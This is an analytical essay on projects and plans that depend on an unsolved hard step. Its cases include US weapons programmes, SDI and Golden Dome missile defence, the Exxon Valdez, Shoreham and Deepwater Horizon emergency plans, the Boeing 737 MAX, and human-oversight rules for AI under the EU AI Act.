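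Groups may also prefer to discuss what they understand. The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson made fun of this in his 1957 book *Parkinson's Law*. His imaginary finance committee approves a nuclear reactor in two and a half minutes and then spends forty-five minutes on a bicycle shed, which everyone can picture and wants to discuss. One member has serious doubts about the reactor but says nothing, because he would have to begin by explaining what a reactor is, and nobody there would admit to not knowing.

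Parkinson's law of triviality holds that the time a committee spends on an item is inversely proportional to the sum of money involved. He was writing satire and had no data, so the law is a conjecture about committees. If it is right, a hard step would be difficult to notice in the minutes of a meeting. They would contain long, competent discussions of the bell, the collar and the paint, and a reader could easily take the short entry on attaching them to the cat to mean that nobody saw a problem.

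The order of the work can also hide a hard step. Sometimes planners have a good reason to leave it until last, since the mice need a bell before they can tie it on. But if the hard step comes last in the ten-step plan, the team has a 63% chance of reaching it after nine successes in a row. Those successes would be good evidence about a similar tenth step, but they are very little evidence about a step that depends on something else.

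In other plans, nobody can test the hard step until they need it. Yudkowsky observes that people can't convince themselves that they have repaired a refrigerator today, because they would soon notice that it was still warm. They can more easily fool themselves about anything in the future, and his main example is a scheme to align a superintelligence that does not exist yet. He presents this as a pattern he has seen over many years, not as the result of a study.

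### When nobody says the step is hard

Anyone who doubts the reactionless drive can appeal to physicists, who agree that momentum is conserved. If a problem is just as difficult but the inventor accepts no authority who could tell him so, Yudkowsky argues that it is even harder to solve, because people know less about what makes it difficult. But it feels easier, because the inventor doesn't have to overcome a consensus and only has to persuade the people around him that he is making progress. Yudkowsky thinks most people would take success at persuading others as a sign that they were right.

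The closest experimental evidence is about reassurance from experts, not the lack of a warning. The psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to people, saying in some cases that scientists understood them and in others that they did not. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists understood the phenomenon. In the fourth experiment, Brown University (2016) reports, the researchers reminded 257 volunteers that a description is not an explanation, but the average rating was still higher when scientists supposedly understood the phenomenon (2.10) than when they did not (1.90).

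The difference is small, but the volunteers had learned nothing from the scientists that could justify it. In a large project, managers may similarly feel they understand the hard step because they assume the engineers do, while each group of engineers assumes that another group is dealing with it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how researchers overrate what they know, suggests that trust in authority could enlarge the illusion if people think a source knows more than it does.

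An authority can therefore make a hard step easier or harder to see, depending on whether the authority admits what nobody knows. Yudkowsky's claim that people think a problem is easier when no expert has called it hard is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving people equally difficult problems, telling only some of the people that experts consider their problem hard, and comparing how confident each group is in its solutions.

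## What happened when large engineering projects counted on unproven technology?

Many large projects begin with technology that nobody has yet made work. Their engineers often succeed in the end, but late and over budget. The best documented cases are US weapons programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has assessed the Pentagon's most expensive programmes every year since 2003. Its auditors compare how well engineers had proved the technology at the start with how much costs later rose and schedules slipped.

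### Technology readiness levels

The auditors use technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale developed from one NASA devised in the 1970s. A technology's level depends on what engineers have demonstrated and in what setting.

| Level | What engineers have demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principles |
| 2 | An idea for using those principles |
| 3 | The critical function, in analysis or a laboratory experiment |
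| 4 | A rough version of the component, in a laboratory |
| 5 | A more faithful version, in conditions that imitate real use |
| 6 | A prototype, in conditions that imitate real use |
| 7 | A prototype, in the conditions of real use |
| 8 | The finished system, in tests |
| 9 | The finished system, in real missions |

GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7. It accepts level 6 for satellites, because engineers can't easily test a prototype in space.

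The levels measure past progress, not the difficulty of what remains. A radio at level 4 may need only time and money, while the "heat exchanger" in the Feynman machine could never have passed level 2. A low level is therefore a reason to look for a hard step, but many technologies at low levels don't have one.

### Cost growth and delay

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed 62 programmes worth more than $950 billion. Only 16% had begun development with all their critical technologies mature. The table compares these programmes with those that began before all of theirs were. Expensive programmes count for more in the weighted averages.

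| Measure | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in development cost, weighted average | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Growth in development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Growth in cost per unit, weighted average | under 1% | 30% |
| Growth in cost per unit, simple average | 21% | 31% |
| Average delay | under 1 month | over 20 months |

Using simple averages widens the gap in development cost from about 30 percentage points to 49, but shrinks the gap in cost per unit from about 29 points to 10. The mature group had only about ten programmes (16% of 62), so one or two unusual ones could have changed its averages a good deal.

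GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes worth more than $2.4 trillion, with particular attention to a fast route the Pentagon created to finish prototypes or field equipment within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route began with immature technologies, some at readiness level 3 or 4. Of eight such programmes still on the route, seven still have immature technologies.

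Eleven programmes had started on the fast route without identifying their critical technologies. The Army took seven years to identify those of the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle, and then judged several immature. A team that hasn't listed the technologies it depends on can't know whether any of them is a hard step. GAO recommends that programmes on this route start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon has agreed.

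### Does immaturity cause the overruns?

Immature technology may accompany the real causes of a programme's problems without being one of them. An ambitious programme is likely to need new technology, but it is also likely to have a complicated design and an optimistic budget. The F-15EX fighter, which GAO praises, began with mature technology and reached full production within five years, but it is also a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its engineers had an easier job in almost every respect.

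Researchers who tried to separate the causes got mixed results. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that programmes with more mature technology kept closer to schedule, but found no such effect on cost. Programmes that finished more of their design drawings early had smaller overruns in both. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) examined 17 programmes and linked lower growth in cost and schedule to demonstrating the technology before development and to two design practices. GAO called this analysis exploratory, and 17 programmes are too few to show how much each practice contributed.

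Other evidence suggests that large cost increases often have causes other than unproven technology. US law requires the Pentagon to investigate programmes whose unit costs grow beyond set limits. In *Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, the Institute for Defense Analyses surveyed 14 investigations from 2010 and 2011. The most common causes were unrealistic schedules, changing requirements, poor government management and outside changes in the number of units ordered. The survey didn't include programmes that stayed within their limits, so it can't show how much each cause raised the risk of exceeding them.

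The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015 Annual Report* (2015) describes research on programmes that set their first budgets when defence money was tight. Their unit costs grew by about 30%, compared with 10% for programmes that began when money was easier to get. Managers competing for scarce money may promise too much. If so, the same optimism could lead them to accept both a low price and an unproven technology.

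Immature technology very probably causes some delay, because a team can't finish a system while a part it needs doesn't work. Its effect on cost is less certain. These figures also don't show how often an immature technology turns out to be a hard step. In GAO's 2007 assessment, 16% of programmes had mature technologies at the start of development, and 67% had them by the time they decided to start production. The second figure leaves out programmes that ended before that decision, but it suggests that engineers solve many such problems during development. Missile defence is a harder case, because its planners have faced some of the same unsolved steps for more than forty years.

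### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners wanted several layers of defence, so that each layer could attack the missiles that had escaped the one before, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* (2026).

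A defender has three chances to intercept an intercontinental missile. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the first is the boost phase, when the missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. The second is while the warhead coasts through space, which takes about 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The last is after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, when it reaches its target in less than a minute.

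The defender has the most time while the warhead is coasting through space, but decoys also work best then. There is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release dozens of balloons and hide the real warhead inside another. Air resistance separates the balloons from the warhead during re-entry, when the defender has only seconds left.

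Destroying a missile in its boost phase would avoid the decoys, because the missile would not have released them yet. But the Soviet Union kept many missiles deep inside its territory, and few weapons could cover the distance in time. Lasers and particle beams were fast enough, since light travels 3,000 km in a hundredth of a second. But SDI needed beams powerful enough to destroy a missile at that range, and nobody knew how to build them.

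In 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of these weapons by a panel with access to classified research. The panel found that chemical lasers needed at least 100 times as much power. Excimer lasers, which produce pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least 10,000 times as much energy per pulse. Particle beams needed accelerators with about 100 times the voltage.

The panel judged that physicists would need a decade or more of intensive research before they could make an informed decision about whether beam weapons would work. The Pentagon's SDI office thought this too pessimistic, but in the same year it planned a first phase that used interceptor rockets instead of beams.

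### Software that has to work the first time

SDI also needed software to track thousands of objects, choose targets and direct the weapons. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked on military systems, joined a Pentagon panel on this problem in 1985 and soon resigned. He explained why in a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

Parnas began by distinguishing software from most other engineering. If a bridge holds under loads of 10 and 20 tonnes, engineers can be confident that it will hold under 15. They can't reason this way about software, because a tiny change in input can make a program follow a different path through its code. A program might track 1,000 objects correctly and fail at 1,001. It can also be in far more states than anyone could test.

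Programmers make large systems dependable by using them in real conditions and correcting the errors they find. They could not do this with SDI, because only a nuclear attack would provide those conditions, and the battle would last about half an hour, too short to correct anything. The programmers would not know in advance how the enemy's missiles and decoys behaved, and the attack might destroy some of their computers and communications.

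Parnas concluded that nobody could have good reason to trust the software. This is a weaker claim than predicting that it would fail, since an untested program might work. But Reagan's plan needed leaders to rely on the shield, so the hard step was knowing that the software worked. Better programmers could not solve that problem, because their software would still be untested.

Later in 1985, a Pentagon panel called the Eastport Group replied that the planners should choose a different design, in which groups of satellites fought with little coordination. Each group's software would then be simpler, and engineers could infer the behaviour of the whole system from tests of its parts. But copies of the same program share the same errors, so an attack that confused one group of satellites might confuse them all. The engineers also couldn't test even one group against real Soviet decoys.

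### Was a partial defence enough?

Other defenders of SDI said critics were demanding perfection from a system that did not need it. Suppose the Soviet Union aimed two warheads at each of 500 American missile silos, one warhead was enough to destroy a silo, and the defence had a 50% chance of stopping each warhead. The defence would stop both warheads aimed at about a quarter of the silos, so about 125 silos would survive. Soviet planners could not know in advance which ones would survive, and might decide not to attack.

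The same defence would let about 500 warheads through, so it would do little to protect cities. A partial defence doesn't need to be nearly perfect, but it gives up most of Reagan's original goal. It also has to cost less than the attacker's response. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, said in 1985 that the United States should not deploy a defence if the Soviet Union could add missiles more cheaply than the defence could stop them.

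SDI might also have had value in negotiations. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev demanded that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the two men left without an agreement. The next year Gorbachev dropped this condition and signed a treaty banning a class of shorter-range nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much SDI influenced him. But a weapon can have bargaining value if an opponent fears it might work, so the programme could have been worth its cost even if the engineering failed.

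The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993. The programme had cost about $30 billion and had put no weapons into service in space.

### What engineers have solved since 1983

The US Army first hit a warhead in space with an interceptor in a 1984 test, and later systems have done the same. Defences against shorter-range weapons have also worked in war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites claims that Israel's Iron Dome disables about 80–90% of the short-range rockets it engages, but argues that this record does not show that a shield against intercontinental missiles would succeed. A city can survive the one or two ordinary rockets in ten that get through, but not a nuclear warhead.

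Beam weapons have improved, but not enough for missile defense. In 2009 Robert Gates, then the US Secretary of Defense, told Congress that a laser carried on a modified Boeing 747 would need to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to fire from a useful distance. The laser destroyed a short-range ballistic missile in its boost phase the next year, but the Pentagon later cancelled the aircraft.

Nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to counter decoys. The United States keeps interceptors in Alaska and California that attack warheads as they coast through space. The American Physical Society's panel expects US defences of this kind to remain weak for the next 15 years, even against North Korea. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the study's first edition.

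Firing more interceptors helps less when the same mistake can make them all miss. If each had a 50% chance of destroying the warhead and they failed independently, four would have a 94% chance between them. But if the defender has mistaken a balloon for the warhead, all four will fly toward the balloon and miss the warhead, even if they work perfectly.

### Minutes to reach a missile

Intercepting missiles in the boost phase would still avoid the decoys, and planners now hope to do this with interceptor rockets. The Society studied this idea in 2003 and found that none of the designs it examined "would be viable for the foreseeable future", according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). Its 2025 study illustrates the difficulty with two North Korean missiles, the older, liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and the newer, solid-fueled Hwasong-18.

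Before the defender can fire, sensors must detect the missile and estimate its direction. The interceptor must then arrive before the missile is moving fast enough to reach the United States. The table gives the panel's times for protecting the whole continental United States. The last column multiplies the time left by 5 km/s, the speed of the panel's faster interceptor. The result is an upper limit on the distance the interceptor can cover, since a real one needs time to reach full speed.

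| Missile | Earliest firing | Latest interception | Time left | Farthest possible reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | 65 s after launch | 260 s | 195 s | 975 km |
| Hwasong-18 | 45 s after launch | 145 s | 100 s | 500 km |

A ship or drone must stay out of range of North Korea's defences, and the panel estimates that safe positions are typically 500 km or more from the point of interception. Some positions off the coast might work against the Hwasong-15, but the panel found no safe position from which an interceptor could protect Boston from the Hwasong-18, even if the defender fired automatically. A 30-second pause to check that the launch was a real attack would shorten the interceptor's reach by about another 135 km.

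Better sensors could let a defender fire at the moment of detection, about 15 seconds earlier than the panel assumes, but this would add at most 75 km to an interceptor's reach. The panel chose a launch site that favours North Korea. Interceptors could reach missiles from some other sites more easily, but North Korea would choose where to launch from. It has already halved the time a defender has by changing its missiles' fuel. Unlike with a reactionless drive, an opponent in missile defence can make a step harder after engineers have solved it.

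Interceptors in orbit could pass directly over North Korea. But each one circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is close enough to help for only a few of those minutes, so most of the fleet is always out of range. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports the Society's estimate that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit.

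Wilkins multiplies this by the roughly 750 missiles that Russia and China may have and gets 1.2 million interceptors. That is too simple, because satellites out of reach of one launch site may be near another. But the number of interceptors needed does grow in proportion to the number of missiles if the attacker launches many at once from the same area. Rockets have become much cheaper since 1983, which makes a large fleet more affordable but does not change how many interceptors the defender needs.

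Computers have also improved enormously, but Parnas's objection about testing still applies. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years, and that no US system has been shown to be capable of stopping even one intercontinental missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. Both led the Society's 2025 study, so their article does not independently confirm it.

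### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a new shield to protect the whole United States against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders, aircraft and drones from any country, including Russia and China. In May he announced that the government had chosen a design for the shield, which he called Golden Dome. The plan combines weapons on land, at sea and in space. It would cost $175 billion and be operational before his term ended, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*.

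As originally announced, Golden Dome looks like a cat-belling plan. The president set a price and a date before anyone had shown how to separate warheads from decoys or stop a large attack in its boost phase. The interceptors it would keep in orbit do not exist yet, though defence companies are eager to build them (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). By August 2026 the programme had committed 90% of its funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026).

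The Pentagon now puts the missile shield's cost at $185 billion, and the Congressional Budget Office puts it at $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the budget office used bad data. Wilkins cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years, and another of up to $6 trillion for the orbiting interceptors alone if they had to stop nearly every missile. Each estimator has to assume some level of performance before pricing it, so none of these figures shows whether the interceptors would work.

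The programme's future also depends on uncertain funding. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that the programme's head has warned it would probably end without additional money. In early October, Congress had still not passed the bill that was supposed to fund the programme in 2027.

Golden Dome's leaders have meanwhile narrowed their first aims to stopping a strike on US leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) and Lamb and Grego. Defending against North Korea would not require stopping hundreds or thousands of Russian and Chinese missiles. But North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each and sophisticated countermeasures. If a defence had an independent 90% chance of stopping each of just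 ten warheads, it would stop all ten only about 35% of the time.

Much of the design is secret, so the planners may have an answer to decoys that outsiders haven't seen. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for the inventor of the reactionless drive, because no law of physics rules out telling a warhead from a balloon, and an enemy who learned the method could design around it. But secrecy also leaves Congress with no public test of whether it is funding a defence that works.

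## What happened when emergency plans counted on steps nobody could perform?

Golden Dome may never face the attack it is designed for, and most emergency plans may never be used either. But a company may need an approved plan before it can run a reactor or load a tanker, and regulators may approve a plan that nobody could carry out.

The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), called plans for disasters that organisations probably cannot handle "fantasy documents". Managers present the plans as promises they can keep, and use them to persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. One example, described in Guillén's (2001) review of the book, is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace postal managers who died. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

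Clarke argues that planners often treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. An electricity company knows how to deal with storms, so it bases its plan for a reactor accident on its storm plans. Guillén finds this convincing but complains that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters worse. He suspects they make disasters worse, because people who trust the plan may put less effort into prevention.

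Planners may know that nobody can perform the hard step in a fantasy document. The document is still a cat-belling plan if they and the regulators let the dangerous work go ahead as though somebody could.

### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil firms, was responsible for the first response. Its plan included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill only because state regulators had insisted, and Alyeska called such a spill "highly unlikely". The table draws on Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989).

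| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots | Good weather at first, then winds of about 60 knots by the third day |
| First response | Booms and skimmers on site within 5 hours | Full emergency crew on site after at least 14 hours |
| Dispersant | No estimate of when it would arrive (9–17 hours in the scenario for a smaller spill) | 4,000 gallons in stock, when crews needed nearly 500,000 |
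| Coordination | Flawless communications | Officials reluctant to make decisions on their own |

Alyeska expected crews to recover half the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in 1990 that crews had rarely recovered more than 10–15% of a large spill.

Some people in Alaska thought the plan was sound and that the organisations had been too slow to use two days of calm water. Clarke doubts that the plan was sound, because not enough dispersant existed and the slick was probably too large for any amount of boom. He also thinks greed is an incomplete explanation, because Alyeska had a reason to save money but the state's regulators had approved the plan too.

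Local fishers had more success with a smaller goal. They bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe and kept the oil out of Sawmill Bay, which had an important salmon hatchery. They could protect one bay without containing a slick that covered 900 square miles by the end of the first week.

### Shoreham

The dispute over the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was about who could carry out an evacuation. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) needed an emergency plan for the ten miles around the plant before it could operate the reactor commercially. Suffolk County had supported the project for years, but in the early 1980s it concluded that no local plan could protect its residents and refused to take part in one.

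LILCO then wrote a plan that relied on its own employees, contractors and federal agencies. A New York court ruled that a private company could not legally perform some of the key tasks. The disputed tasks included directing traffic, towing cars and sounding the sirens. In October 1985 an appeal board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1985) agreed that LILCO could not carry out an adequate plan without the legal authority to perform such tasks.

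The commission itself disagreed the next year. According to the legal publisher ELR, it told its licensing board to assume that the county would act responsibly in a real emergency and use LILCO's plan. County officials probably would have tried to help during a meltdown, but they had refused to practise, so they would have been using another organisation's plan for the first time.

LILCO held a drill on 13 February 1986. Federal officials planned to stand in for the missing state and county officials, so the county made it a crime to play such a role, according to the Reagan Library's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*. At about 10:40 during the drill, an evaluator told a LILCO coordinator that a gravel truck and three cars were blocking an evacuation route. The coordinator tried to verify the report before telling the colleagues who could act on it.

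The head of the evacuation heard about the truck from a federal official at about 12:13. A road crew reported at 13:30 that it had cleared the road, and 15 minutes later LILCO approved a message warning the public about the truck. This timeline comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), in which three judges found fundamental flaws in the plan, mostly in communications. More practice might have corrected many of these flaws.

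Practicing the plan could not show whether emergency workers would stay at their posts or go home to their families. In *Direct Testimony of Dr. Kai T. Erikson on Behalf of Suffolk County*, the sociologist Kai Erikson addressed this conflict with surveys of volunteer firemen and school bus drivers. LILCO's witness Russell Dynes, who led the Disaster Research Center, reported that its researchers had conducted more than 6,000 interviews and that he could not find one case of a worker abandoning an emergency job. People's behavior in past disasters is usually better evidence than their predictions of what they would do, but few of those disasters involved radiation.

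According to *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012), LILCO eventually persuaded federal emergency officials that an evacuation could work. By then it had agreed to sell the plant to the state for a dollar so the state could close it. The commission issued the operating licence six weeks after that agreement. LILCO had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on a plant that never supplied electricity, and nobody found out whether the evacuation plan would have worked.

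### Half a million barrels a day

On 20 April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas, killed eleven people and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had claimed in its response plan that skimming vessels could recover 491,721 barrels of oil a day. By 6 July, crews had burned 238,095 barrels and the skimmers had recovered a total of 67,143, according to Legal Planet's *Another Information Gap in the Gulf* (2010). At the rate BP claimed, the skimmers would have recovered that total in less than three and a half hours.

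That comparison is a little unfair, because no fleet could skim more oil than the well released. The claimed capacity was nearly ten times the highest estimates of the flow, according to IADC's *BP's Role*. The government later estimated that the well released 4.9 million barrels in 87 days, or about 56,000 a day. On that basis, crews had skimmed about 1.5% of the oil released by 6 July and burned about 5.5%. BP argued that the estimate was too high, but even if the well had released half as much, skimming and burning would have removed only about 14%.

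Regulators could have found problems in the plan just by reading it. According to Legal Planet, BP listed storage for less than 300,000 barrels, which skimmers would have filled in under 15 hours at the claimed rate. Five oil companies had used the same small contractor to write their plans for the Gulf. SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* reports that three of the plans gave a telephone number for a scientist who had died in 2005, and four discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

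The official method of measuring skimming capacity also made such claims easy to make. Caplis explains in *How Much is Enough?* that US agencies had adopted it after the Exxon Valdez spill. Planners multiplied the hourly capacity of a skimmer's pump by 24 and took 20% of the result, so a pump that could move 1,000 barrels an hour counted as 4,800 barrels a day.

But a skimmer can collect only the oil it reaches. Suppose it sweeps a strip 30 metres wide at 0.4 metres per second, through a slick 0.1 millimetres thick. It reaches 0.0012 cubic metres of oil per second, which is about 27 barrels an hour, or 330 in a 12-hour day. A larger pump would raise the official figure without collecting any more oil.

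### Stopping a well under 5,000 feet of water

Skimming could not have stopped the leak. The campaign group PEER noted that BP's response plan did not cover how to stop a deepwater blowout. BP's separate exploration plan included one method, a relief well, which engineers drill into the damaged well to plug it from below. The method was proven, but BP expected it to take about 100 days. *Stopping the Spill*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that BP had no other tested way to stop the flow if the blowout preventer failed.

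The blowout preventer was a 53-foot stack of valves and cutting devices on the seabed. Only one of the cutting devices could slice through the drill pipe and completely close the well, and it failed to seal the well. Engineers tried for about two weeks to operate the stack with underwater robots. For nearly ten days, some of their commands went to the wrong device because the rig's owner had changed the plumbing without properly recording it.

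Other methods had worked in shallow water, but nobody had proved them at this depth. In early May BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome to collect oil from the larger leak. Deep water is cold and under high pressure, so methane from the well combined with seawater to form an icy slush, which clogged the dome and made it float. BP had planned to melt the slush with warm water once the dome was in place, but had not expected slush to form on the way down.

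BP had told the Interior Department that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High". A senior manager later told investigators that his engineers had put it at 50% at best, and other experts said the industry had widely expected the dome to fail. BP was also designing for too little oil. The government then estimated the flow at 5,000 barrels a day, about a twelfth of its later estimate for the same period.

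The industry was unprepared because it had not planned for a blowout that the preventer could not stop, and the regulator lacked the expertise to challenge it. Two of the regulator's employees recalled that when senior officials asked what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

BP stopped the flow on 15 July with a capping stack, a new set of valves fitted above the failed preventer. The pressure inside then rose less than expected, which suggested that oil might be escaping underground. The government's scientific advisers wanted to reopen the well, but officials had agreed beforehand to allow 24 hours for a reading in this range. Overnight, Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey showed that a partly emptied reservoir could explain the pressure without a large leak. The well stayed shut, and in September BP used the relief well to seal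 it permanently.

The step was therefore possible, and engineers with almost unlimited money took 87 days to work out how to perform it. The commission's staff concluded that much of that work could have been done before anyone drilled the well. Because it was done afterwards, oil escaped the whole time the engineers worked on it.

Offshore operators in the Gulf must now show that they have access to a capping stack and the vessels to deploy it. In a 2012 drill, a crew lowered one through nearly 7,000 feet of water and connected it to a simulated wellhead. No oil was rushing out, but the drill was much better evidence that a well could be capped than BP had in 2010. Skimming has changed less. Regulators have developed a calculator that gives more realistic estimates of how much oil a vessel will encounter, but the oil is still as hard to collect.

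### Leaving the hard step to a person

Planners can also assign the hard step to a human operator. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explained why this often fails in factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest.

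The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments during and after the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that even motivated observers missed more signals after about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so even experienced operators become less able to run a plant by hand after years of watching a computer do it. They may also have only seconds to work out what the machine was doing when it failed. Simulators help with known faults, but nobody can program in a fault they haven't foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

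Bainbridge also wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer makes decisions because it makes them better or faster than people can. The operator can't check each decision as it happens, and if he disagrees with the computer, he has no good way to tell which of them is right.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In each crash, the sensor was wrong and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

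The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately recognise an unwanted movement and counteract it with the ordinary controls. It also assumed that, if necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure that included switching off the electric motor MCAS used.

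Boeing's engineers had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would have, but they did not simulate the sensor failure. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find the important problem among several alarms while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down.

The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. The step was therefore possible, but Boeing needed nearly every crew to perform it. The safety board found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed, and recommended that manufacturers account for all the alarms a failure could cause.

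Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they showed a high angle. The US aviation regulator also required new training. Training makes the pilots' step easier, but the software changes probably matter more, because they make pilots much less likely to need to perform it.

### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments now rely on people to catch AI systems' mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

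The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using faulty systems. In Clarke's terms, such a policy would be a fantasy document.

Experiments give some support to this view. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All of them knew how to read a scan, so many gave up a judgement they could have made correctly on their own.

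*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and to reduce it where the AI was better. This fits Bainbridge's argument and suggests that oversight will become harder as AI improves.

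*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a case where human oversight worked. Because of a technical fault, software at an American child welfare hotline sometimes showed staff the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had not been told about the fault, but they could compare the score with what callers said and with the family's records.

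Defenders also reply that Article 14 requires more than a person who can press a stop button. Developers must make the system understandable, and the organisations that use it must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. Even an overseer who misses subtle errors might stop a system that has obviously failed, and victims would have somebody to hold responsible.

These replies are strongest where overseers have time and their own source of information, as the hotline staff did. They are weaker where a person sees little except the machine's answer, or is less able than the machine to judge it, as could happen to people judging the work of AI researchers. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies should have to show evidence that their overseers can do the job, so that others could check this assumption.

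Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, companies could plant known errors among test cases and count how many their overseers catch.

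## When is it reasonable to begin before the hard step is solved?

Assuming a problem is already solved can be a good way to start on it. Mathematicians have used this method for more than two thousand years. Several famous engineering projects also began before anyone knew how to finish them, though their planners handled the unsolved step very differently from the mice.

### Working back from the answer

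Greek geometers used a method they called analysis, which Pappus of Alexandria described in the 4th century. The geometer supposes he has already found what he is looking for, asks what it could follow from, and works backward until he reaches something he knows how to do. He then constructs the figure by reversing the steps, a process Pappus called synthesis.

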